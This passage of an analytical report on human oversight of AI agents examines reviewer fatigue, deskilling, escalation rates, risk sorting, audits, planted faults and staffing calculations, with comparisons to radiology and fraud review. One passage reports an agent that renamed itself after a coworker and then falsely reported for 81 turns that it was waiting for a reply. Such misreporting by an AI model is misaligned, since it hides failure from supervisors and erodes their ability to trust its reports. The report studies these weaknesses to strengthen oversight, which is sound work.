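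The effect of raising a reviewer's threshold depends on where it started. In the earlier model of the prevalence effect, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 adds 14 percentage points to the share of faults missed, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 34. If people who approve an agent's actions already require strong evidence before they refuse one, a long session could reduce their detections more than it reduced the mammogram readers'.

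Pesenti's participants had no professional training, and their accuracy didn't decline over 150 pictures. People may not need that training to keep their accuracy steady, at least in a short session. But the researchers chose 150 pictures to avoid tiring participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would hold for a whole afternoon.

Lost sleep probably affects people who review AI output, but the radiology studies disagree about how much long hours and night work matter. They give no usable estimate for an office worker who checks chatbot replies during an ordinary day.

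### Not transferable: any particular number of items or seconds

Even if 26 scans a shift were the right limit for brain and spine scans, we couldn't use it to work out how many contracts or shell commands a person can check, because the items in AI review vary too much. Even among the short programs that Dissanayake and colleagues used, most people fixed one silent fault and almost nobody fixed another. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks, so people had little sense of which programs needed more time.

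AI output also changes faster than disease does. Breast cancer looks much the same from one year to the next, but a new model may make different mistakes from the last one. Even a good measurement of how long people need to check AI output would have to be repeated as models change.

### Does using AI erode the skills needed to check it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI review makes people worse at reviewing ("oversight degrades the overseer"), which is a stronger claim than that it is hard.

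The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over when the machine fails. By the same argument, a developer who leaves the coding to an agent writes less code, gets worse at spotting mistakes in it, and knows less about the program under review. The developer is then least prepared for rare and difficult failures, where a human is most needed.

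Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If companies train agents on users' approvals, people who approve without much thought will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next agent's work would then be harder to check properly.

The most direct evidence from image reading that people lose a skill they already have comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez reports that after AI came into routine use, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 examinations. It compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after and had no randomised control group, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

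*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
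| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall equals an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different growths.

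The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, however. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. People who oversee AI would rarely benefit from this, since they seldom stop using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

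Other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring, but their evidence is weak. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

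The rest of the evidence in Mitchell's paper is less directly related to the claim. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but it didn't test whether they could still catch mistakes. In blog posts and interviews, many developers describe the work as tedious and say they feel distant from the code, but this doesn't show that they have lost the ability to read it.

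There is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work, though this is different from losing a skill they already have. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who had done the same tasks without it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also found that coding agents let people finish tasks without understanding the code. This matters for oversight because someone who doesn't understand a program will struggle to think of a test that exposes its faults.

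None of these studies tested whether months of reviewing AI output make people worse at reviewing it. Reviewing can also build skill. Dissanayake's participants caught more silent faults after they had seen their earlier results, although the experiment was short. Mitchell and colleagues are right that companies shouldn't count on people adapting to agents as they adapted to search engines, since agents take actions and their abilities change quickly. Their evidence suggests that overseeing AI could erode people's skills, but doesn't yet show that it generally does.

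### Where AI review can be easier

A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan may need a biopsy to find out what it is, but people checking AI output can often search the source documents or run the program themselves.

Software can also point reviewers to the relevant evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that cites the relevant court documents for people checking whether a case meets the requirements for a judgment. With the tool, their accuracy improved by 6.0% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. AI marks on mammograms, by contrast, didn't reliably save readers time.

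Other AI systems can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a person using these tools might have to sort through many of them.

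The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions of information from the paper. The physicians who checked messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors. People might therefore help most by looking for omissions and leaving visible mistakes to software, but those physicians still missed at least two thirds of the omissions.

These advantages are greatest in programming. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that software can check other software and that programming errors tend to surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. A developer who chooses the right test finds a fault within minutes, while a mammogram reader may wait years for a missed cancer to appear.

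## Can asking for fewer reviews make oversight safer?

A coding agent that asks for approval five times a day may be safer than one that asks 500 times. A person could read five requests carefully, but with 500 they may stop reading and approve the one dangerous command along with the rest. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses this comparison to argue that beyond some point, sending people more actions to review lets more dangerous ones through.

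### A simulated reviewer who wears out

Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. He chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 of them safe and 83 dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and an AI model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that score above a threshold go to a person, and the others run immediately. The escalation rate is the share of actions that go to a person.

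The person in this set-up is a formula. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further item n:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th item, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if a person reviews everything |
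|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if the reviewer sees everything, and about 35 if the reviewer sees 64% of the actions. The 35 include some that ran without review because their risk scores were too low.

This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer's reliability declines. If reliability never fell, an extra review could only help, and the safest policy would be to review everything. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real people, since none took part in this one.

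The assumed decline is also much steeper than in most field studies. The reviewer in Turan's model loses 80 percentage points of sensitivity in 40 items, while the Norwegian readers lost about four points between the 10th and 200th mammogram. The apparent drop among Anthropic's testers, who went from refusing about 17% of dangerous commands to 5%, is closer to the model's.

Real reviewers also miss some dangerous actions when fresh. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 70% of them, and fatigue lowers that rate by the same proportion as it would for a perfect reviewer. The safest escalation rate stays the same, but 59% of dangerous actions get through at that rate, compared with 70% under full review. The benefit of asking for fewer reviews is then about 11 points instead of 15. For a reviewer who starts at 17%, it is less than three points.

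The danger labels are also uncertain, because they are one person's judgment. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three agreed only moderately. The most pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe.

The order of the items also matters. Even a worn-out reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so extra reviews do harm only when they come before something more important and use up the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer could take the riskiest items first, reviewing the others afterwards would never let more danger through. Someone checking last week's chatbot conversations can work in that order, but someone answering approval prompts can't, because the agent needs each answer before it continues. Protecting that person's attention therefore requires leaving some prompts out.

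### When should a machine ask a person?

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on "learning to defer", which studies when a machine should decide a case itself and when it should pass the case to a person. The simplest approach dates from 1970 and passes a case to a person when the machine is unsure. Later methods also estimate whether the person would do better, but most assume that people never tire and can take any number of cases.

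*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people never tire. Its system, FALCON, learns to assign each image in a series to an AI or a person, based partly on how many images the person has already handled. It is designed to maximise overall accuracy while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. In the simulations, people improve during a short warm-up, then decline, and recover only between sessions.

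FALCON beat four rival methods on four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between person and machine. On the everyday objects, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best rival 71.0. On the other sets, its lead was about 1 to 1.5 points.

FALCON's advantage depended on how fast people tired. When Zhang and colleagues trained every method on the same pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by five points with people who tired rapidly and by less than one point with people who stayed accurate. For the latter group, no method of sharing the work between person and machine helped much.

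One test used a decline measured in real people. Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale reported in 1997 that mammogram readers' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best with this decline, but the reviewer was simulated and the images were of colon tissue, not mammograms. The much larger English study of mammogram readers found no significant fall in sensitivity, so the decline may not be typical even of mammography. The simulated reviewers also made mistakes at random, whereas real people make more mistakes on hard cases.

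*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that divides cases among reviewers without giving anyone more than they can handle. It estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise errors, weighted by how serious they are. A missed fraud, for example, can count for much more than a false alarm.

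The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts who differed in skill but never tired. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. Compared with assigning cases at random, it reduced the cost by between 1% and 19%, calculated from the published costs.

DeCCaF shows the value of giving each case to the right reviewer when the amount of review is fixed, and FALCON shows the value of timing requests around reviewers' fatigue when they are subject to it. Neither supports a general rule that less review is safer.

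### Sorting by risk

The usual way to ask for fewer reviews is to show people only the items most likely to be faulty. This makes faults more common among the items they see, which should reduce the prevalence effect. In the DeCCaF experiment, 1.1% of all applications were fraudulent. A screening model, set to flag 5% of legitimate applications, chose which ones reached the analysts, and about 11% of those were fraudulent.

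However, nobody looks at the faults that the sorting misses. The screening model caught 57.9% of the frauds in a preliminary test and 52.1% in the months that followed, so almost half of the frauds in those months never reached an analyst. The drop also suggests that a company has to keep checking its sorting as fraudsters, or AI models, change.

Sorting output so that people review less of it improves safety only if their closer attention to the rest makes up for the faults they never see. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 faults when they review everything. If sorting halves their work but hides 10 of the faults, they must catch 60 of the remaining 90, or 67%, to catch as many as before.

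It is hard to make oversight safer by asking attentive experts for fewer reviews. Eliminating the Norwegian readers' entire decline of about four points wouldn't make up for a sorting system that hid 5% of the cancers. The MASAI trial avoided this problem by having one person read even the lowest-risk women's mammograms, so its good results don't justify skipping human review.

Sorting is much less risky when people are clicking through approval prompts. If the drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands caught by Anthropic's testers was a real decline, a system that kept everyone at 17% could hide two thirds of those commands, and slightly more would still be caught than at 5%. But about 94% would get through, so these reviewers would need much more help than a shorter queue.

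### Automated checks and plans

An automated check can block an action without asking anyone. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the planted commands that its testers saw, far more than the testers blocked. The check uses computing time, and it delays work whenever it blocks something harmless.

Checks do worse when the right answer is a matter of judgment. Turan's risk scorer had to send a person nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing a dangerous one. A stronger AI model could safely let only a few actions skip review. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, so a check should do better on ordinary work, where most actions are plainly harmless.

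People may also review less carefully when they know that software has already been used to check the work. British mammogram readers caught fewer of the cancers that an AI had left unmarked than they did when reading without the AI. A company that adds an automated check should therefore measure again what share of the remaining errors its reviewers catch, because that share may have fallen.

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of prompts with one decision, and Claude Code users seem to take that decision more seriously than individual prompts. The danger is that an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

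Software could compare each action with the approved plan and ask the user only when the two differ. This would catch an agent that deleted a folder nobody had mentioned. It might not catch the agent in the earlier invoice example, because sending a report to the auditor matches the plan.

### Random samples and planted faults

If most actions run without review, somebody needs to find out what errors they contain. Checking a random sample does this and takes little reviewer time. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unreviewed actions are faulty.

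An upper limit of 1% still allows 100 faulty actions a day if the agent takes 10,000 unreviewed actions a day. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit rises to about 1.7%. Reading the sample takes ten hours at two minutes per action, and any harm the reviewers find has already happened.

Random samples can also make comparisons between reviewers fairer. Alves and colleagues point out that a system like DeCCaF may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than everyone else's. They suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those.

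An employer can measure reviewers directly by seeding their work with items it knows are faulty, as airports do when they show screeners pictures of weapons. It could plant a wrong figure in a chatbot's answer, or show a dangerous command in an approval prompt without letting it run.

A few planted faults are too few to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. Someone who reviews 200 items a day, of which 1% are planted, would need ten weeks to see 100 planted faults. A team of ten would see that many in a week, so employers can measure a team's performance much sooner than an individual's.

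The score also depends on which faults the employer plants. An employer who planted only faults like the ignored refunds, which most people fixed, would wrongly conclude that reviewers also catch faults like the merged classes. Faults taken from real incidents are probably better than invented ones, though they leave out faults nobody has noticed yet.

Planted faults might improve detection as well as measure it. In the laboratory, bursts of targets with feedback improved detection. But adding a few faults may not change what reviewers expect to find. The Boston radiologists still missed 30% of cancers even though the researchers' added cases had roughly tripled the prevalence of cancer. Planting many more faults would take time that reviewers could spend on real items.

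### Breaks and rotation

In Turan's model, five fresh reviewers who each checked 25 of the 125 actions would catch every dangerous one, and nobody would have to skip any reviews. Mitchell and colleagues likewise urge companies to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise signs of fatigue.

The evidence for short breaks is weaker than this advice suggests. Airport screeners who took breaks detected no more than those who didn't, and the English mammogram readers had no significant loss of sensitivity that a break could restore. Breaks make the most sense when people can't control the pace or have worked for many hours, and they cost little compared with a second reviewer.

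A break is also unlikely to undo a habit that developed over months, as this one seems to have among people who review code written by agents. Moving these reviewers to other work for a few weeks might help, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Rotating reviewers can do harm if the new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has been doing. Hossain's participants approved far fewer unsafe actions when they could see the relevant earlier steps, so a rested reviewer who lacks that history may do worse than a tired one who remembers it. Changing reviewers only between tasks would avoid most of this problem.

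### Does a second reviewer catch what the first one misses?

Suppose an AI system produces 100 faults, and two reviewers each miss 20% of them. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, she misses 20% of the 20 faults that the first overlooked, so four faults get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

Keeping the reviewers apart isn't enough to make their errors independent, because some faults, like faint shadows on a scan, are hard for anyone to see. In each row of the table, a reviewer working alone misses 20 of 100 faults.

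| The 100 faults | Missed by both reviewers |
|---|---|
| All equally hard, each missed 20% of the time | 4 |
| 75 easy ones, missed 5% of the time, and 25 hard ones, missed 65% of the time | 11 |
| 80 that everyone catches and 20 that nobody catches | 20 |

In the middle row, the reviewers never influence each other, yet almost three times as many faults get through as the simple multiplication predicts. In the last row, the second reviewer catches no faults that the first missed.

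Even a person and a program can miss the same things. Anthropic's testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch.

Employers can make two reviewers' errors less similar by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second, or by giving them different jobs, such as reading a program's code and running tests on it. Either reviewer should be able to stop an item. Requiring a majority doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, as the vote among students who sorted blood cells showed.

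Letting either reviewer stop an item also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 5% of sound items by mistake, together they flag almost 10%. A second review doubles the work, so without extra staff, each reviewer would have half as long for each item, which could cancel the benefit. Double review therefore makes most sense for a small number of high-risk items.

### arXiv limits what comes in

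Reviewers can also be overloaded because they receive too much work, however well their employer sorts it. Reid and colleagues list this among the failures to expect from AI agents, with reviewers reaching capacity before they can intervene. One response is to limit how much work is sent to them.

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, did this on 1 October 2026. Volunteer moderators check what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make some research faster. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

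Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to cause trouble, and arXiv's moderators restricted those who did. Now arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and decide what to expect of authors who use AI.

Total submissions still rose in the limit's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the limit by, since submissions might have risen even faster without it.

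The limit may have only a small effect, though, because it doesn't reduce submissions from the many people who each submit one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) accepts that the moderators are under pressure but objects to the principle. She argues that the amount of science entering the record should depend on how much is being done, but now depends on how much time moderators have. She also notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. That may deter careless papers, but it also penalises a scientist whose paper a moderator rejects by mistake.

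A limit per person is a crude way to protect reviewers because it ignores quality. It delays a productive scientist's excellent third paper but lets someone else's worthless first paper go straight to the moderators. Sorting papers by risk would use the moderators' time better if software could reliably recognise the worthless ones.

A software company could apply the same idea by limiting how many AI-written changes each developer may have waiting for review. The company would lose some useful work, and developers might respond by making each change bigger. But having no limit is risky too. At the company that told its developers to double their output, far more changes went into the code without human review.

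## How many reviewers would oversight of AI need?

arXiv limited the work that reached its moderators. An organisation can also hire enough reviewers for the work it has, and simple division gives a first estimate of how many:

reviewers = (items per day × escalation rate × mean time per item × readers per item) ÷ productive review hours per person per day

The number of readers per item is one, or two if a second person rechecks everything. Productive hours are the hours left in a shift after breaks, meetings, messages and training.

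Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each takes 30 actions an hour for eight hours a day, for a total of 120,000 actions a day. Nobody seems to have published the mean time people need to check an agent's action properly, so this example uses the 69 seconds that mammogram readers in England averaged per woman. It also assumes 5.5 productive hours a day for each reviewer, as in the earlier estimate of a radiologist's day.

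Checking every action would take 2,300 hours a day, or about 418 reviewers, nearly one for each agent. Checking 5% of the actions would take 115 hours, or about 21 reviewers. But the 5% that most need checking may well be the complicated ones. At four minutes each, they would take about 73 reviewers.

### Why the median is misleading

The 69 seconds from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues is a mean, and it is almost double the median of 36 seconds because a few cases take very long. For example, if nine cases take 36 seconds each and a tenth takes just over six minutes, the median is 36 seconds and the mean is 69.

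Staffing plans based on the median review time don't account for how long slow cases take, such as the six-minute one. A manager who used the median to plan for 120,000 actions would hire 218 people, who could check only about half of the actions. Hossain's experiment on approval prompts reported median times between 16 and 39 seconds, so plans based on those figures would probably understate the staff needed.

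The mean can also be too high. If some of the longest times include phone calls, and the manager has already subtracted phone calls from the productive hours, the calculation counts those calls twice.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table starts from the case with 5% of actions reviewed and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| 1% of actions reviewed | 4 |
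| 10% of actions reviewed | 42 |
| 8 seconds per action | 2 |
| 4 minutes per action | 73 |
| 10 minutes per action | 182 |
| Two readers per action | 42 |
| 4 productive hours a day | 29 |
| 7 productive hours a day | 16 |
| 5,000 agents | 209 |

The number of reviewers depends most on time per item and the escalation rate, which are also the least certain inputs, and least on productive hours, which can't vary much. Errors in the inputs multiply. If the company has to review 10% of actions instead of 5%, and each review takes four minutes and two readers, it needs about 291 people instead of 21.

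If each reviewer is away for 40 of the year's 260 weekdays because of holidays, illness and training, the company must employ about 25 to have 21 at work on a given day.

The low staffing figure in the row for eight seconds assumes that reviewers work about as fast as people did in Yan's experiment, where they let through two fifths of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The time people currently take is therefore a poor basis for planning. It would be better to measure how many planted faults reviewers catch at several speeds, choose an acceptable catch rate, and hire enough people to review at the speed that achieves it.

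The time reviewers need also depends on how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions tables. When they had to type in the right value after flagging a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A staffing plan should therefore include time to deal with the errors reviewers find, because without it they have a reason to overlook them.

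### Why reviewers can't be busy all the time

Dividing the day's total review hours by the hours each reviewer works gives a large enough team for the day's work, but requests arrive unevenly. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for the six requests that arrive at eleven.

In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random and vary in length. Her utilisation, *u*, is the share of her shift that she spends reviewing. The average wait before she starts on a request is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average review time.

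| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Wait if reviews take 69 seconds | Wait if reviews take 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 10 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 22 minutes | 76 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 70% to 90% gets 29% more work out of the reviewer but makes requests wait almost four times as long. Real waits could be even longer, because queues grow when review times vary more. The mean review time is about 1.4 times the median in this model but was 1.9 times the median in breast screening, which suggests that real review times vary more than the model assumes.

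Agents lose working time when they have to stop and wait for approval. In the worked case, with 5% of actions reviewed, each agent requests 1.5 approvals an hour. If each request takes ten minutes to reach a reviewer, the agent is idle for a quarter of the time. This gives its owner a reason to turn approvals off and the reviewer a reason to hurry.

If ten reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time share one queue instead of keeping separate ones, the average wait falls from nine times the length of a review to about two thirds of it. But a reviewer who picks up the next request from any of 500 agents won't have the history that helped Hossain's participants refuse unsafe actions. A developer who approves her own agent's actions has that history, but has no other reviewers to share the queue with.

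Audits of finished work don't keep any agent waiting, so auditors can be busy for nearly all their productive hours.

### Nights and weekends

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed around the clock takes at least 4.2 people who each work 40 hours a week. If each person is away for eight weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, it takes about five. If somebody must be actively reviewing at every moment, and each person can do that for only 5.5 hours a day, it takes about seven.

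This minimum applies even if the agents need help only once a night. A small company may therefore find it cheaper to have its agents wait until morning before taking risky steps, while a large one can spread the cost over more agents. If the 500 agents in the worked case ran around the clock, all week, they would need about 88 reviewers instead of 21.

A job can also grow into more work than one person can do without anybody noticing. At the Dutch hospital studied in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*, the number of radiology staff on call stayed the same while their workload rose fourfold. The fourfold rise depends on an unusually low first year, with 1,253 examinations in January 2006 compared with 2,980 in January 2007. From January 2007 to January 2020, the workload rose by 62%.

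Even so, the number of examinations fell by 8% over those 13 years. The work grew because CT scans, which take much longer than X-rays, rose from 323 to 817 a month. A manager who counted examinations would have thought the team had less to do. The workload of people who review agents could also grow while their number of reviews falls, if software takes over the easy approvals and leaves them the hard ones.

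### Supervising agents while they run

Some people watch over several running agents and step in when one needs help, instead of approving single actions. Researchers in robotics, notably Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, estimated in the early 2000s how many robots one person could handle in this way. They called the number fan-out:

fan-out = (time a robot can run unattended ÷ time it then needs from a person) + 1

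If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents, because the other five run while she deals with one. But she is then busy all the time, so any agent that needs help early has to wait. If she is to be busy at most 70% of the time, she can supervise four.

The 70% limit comes from research on people who control machines. In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had people redirect simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. Performance dropped markedly once people were busy more than about 70% of the time, and the researchers proposed that level as a staffing threshold.

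This is thin evidence for a general limit. Missiles in flight impose deadlines that most office work doesn't, and busier people also had more to keep track of, so busyness alone may not have caused the drop. Queues are a separate reason to leave slack, but they get longer gradually, with no sudden change at 70%. Seventy percent is a reasonable figure to start planning with, and a company should then measure its own reviewers. It should also avoid applying the limit twice, since 5.5 hours is already 69% of an eight-hour shift.

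Fan-out depends heavily on how much attention each agent needs. If the supervisor takes two minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can help it, the four minutes become six, and the number of agents she can supervise at 70% falls from four to three.

It is harder to know how long an agent can safely run alone. Unlike a robot that has stopped moving, an agent that has gone wrong can still appear to be working. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked 20 minutes into the 22-minute run would have found an agent that seemed to be waiting for a coworker.

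The next table compares the staff that different kinds of oversight would need for the same 500 agents if each agent finished one task an hour.

| What people do | Time needed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 69 seconds each | 418 |
| Approve 5% of actions | 4 minutes each | 73 |
| Review every finished task | 10 minutes each | 121 |
| Supervise running agents | 4 minutes after every 20 | 125 |
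| Audit 300 random actions a day | 4 minutes each | 4 |

These numbers of reviewers provide different levels of protection. The four auditors cost the least and can't prevent anything, but only their workload doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. A random sample of 300 actions gives almost the same precision whether the agents took 100,000 actions or ten million.

### How much review do agents need?

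The escalation rate in these examples is a guess. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an organisation could calculate this rate from the reliability it wants. The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' records. In one kind of audit, the system had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

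Each system gave a verdict and said how confident it was. The researchers calculated what would happen if verdicts below some level of confidence went to a clinician and the others stood:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed verdicts)

Each system's confidence threshold was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. A system qualified if the test showed with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%. The calculation assumed that 90% of the reviewed verdicts would be correct. The table shows six of the systems that qualified.

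| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to a person | Lowest accuracy of reviewed verdicts that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 78.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. At ten minutes per review, a hospital with 1,000 audits a day would need nine reviewers for Claude Sonnet 5 and twelve for GPT-5.4.

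Stated confidence was still useful for both systems. To allow for luck, the researchers chose thresholds that reached 81% on the first half of the cases. Reviewers picking cases at random would have had to check nearly half of them to reach 81% with either system.

Some differences in the table have causes other than how well a system's confidence predicts its errors. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax-M3 but needed far more review, because it reported only certain confidence values and the nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that was good enough sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 would have sent only 10.9% of cases to people, but it narrowly failed to qualify.

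The researchers also found that every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases by the time the target reached 85%. This high review rate follows mostly from the method. Adding the five-point margin to 85% gives 90%, which is the accuracy they assumed for reviewed cases. The verdicts that systems kept were less accurate than that, so only almost complete review could reach 90%. With better reviewers, the same agents would need less review.

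The 90% figure is the weakest part of the study, because no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 was right on slightly under half of the cases it would have sent to a person. To reach 90% accuracy on those cases, reviewers would have to correct about four fifths of its mistakes without changing any right answers. The system would still qualify if they corrected about two fifths. In Dissanayake's experiment, people fixed 39% of the silent faults in an agent's code. Clinicians may do better with patients' records, but a hospital would need to test this before relying on the staffing figure.

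Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data labelling and AI evaluation. The percentages also apply only to these models and this kind of audit. The method is more useful than the numbers, and a company could repeat it with its own work and reviewers.

### How real workforces compare

England's breast screening shows that the actual number of reviewers can be much higher than the formula gives. In the data that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed, two people read the mammograms of each of 1.07 million women. At 69 seconds per reading, that is about 41,000 hours of work. A team of 34 could have done it by reading mammograms 5.5 hours a day for 220 days. Instead, 360 people at dozens of centres shared the work, spending an average of about 114 hours each.

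Most of those readers presumably spent the rest of the year on other work. A full-time team of 34 would look more efficient, but each member would do around 63,000 readings a year instead of 6,000. The evidence that mammogram readers stay accurate through a long session comes from people with the lighter load, so it may not apply to a full-time team.

Supervising driverless taxis is more like supervising AI agents. When a car's software can't confidently choose what to do, it can request guidance from a person at a remote centre. Cruise, an American company that later gave up its taxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received help 2 to 4% of the time. At 3%, an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would be busy 45 to 60% of the time, which leaves plenty of spare time to handle requests that overlap.

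The ratio counts only assistants on duty, so it understates the labour required. If the cars ran around the clock, each assistant's post would need at least 4.2 employees, or roughly one employee for every four or five cars. The arrangement also depends on the cars requesting help when they need it, because an assistant with 20 cars isn't watching any of them closely enough to notice when one makes a mistake with high confidence and doesn't request help.

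Social media companies employ far more reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many people moderate content, and Reuters reported in November 2023 that X had 2,294 moderators, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. Calculating the average time per decision would also require the number of posts they reviewed and the hours they worked. A platform may have more moderators because it reviews posts more carefully or because it has more posts to review.

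Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how often people or software approve agents' actions, but no AI company appears to publish how many people review agent activity, how long they take or what share of faults they catch. OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many reviewers would be needed. In its illustrative snapshot, 7.2% of actions would have interrupted a user. At that rate, the worked case would need about 30 reviewers if each review took 69 seconds.

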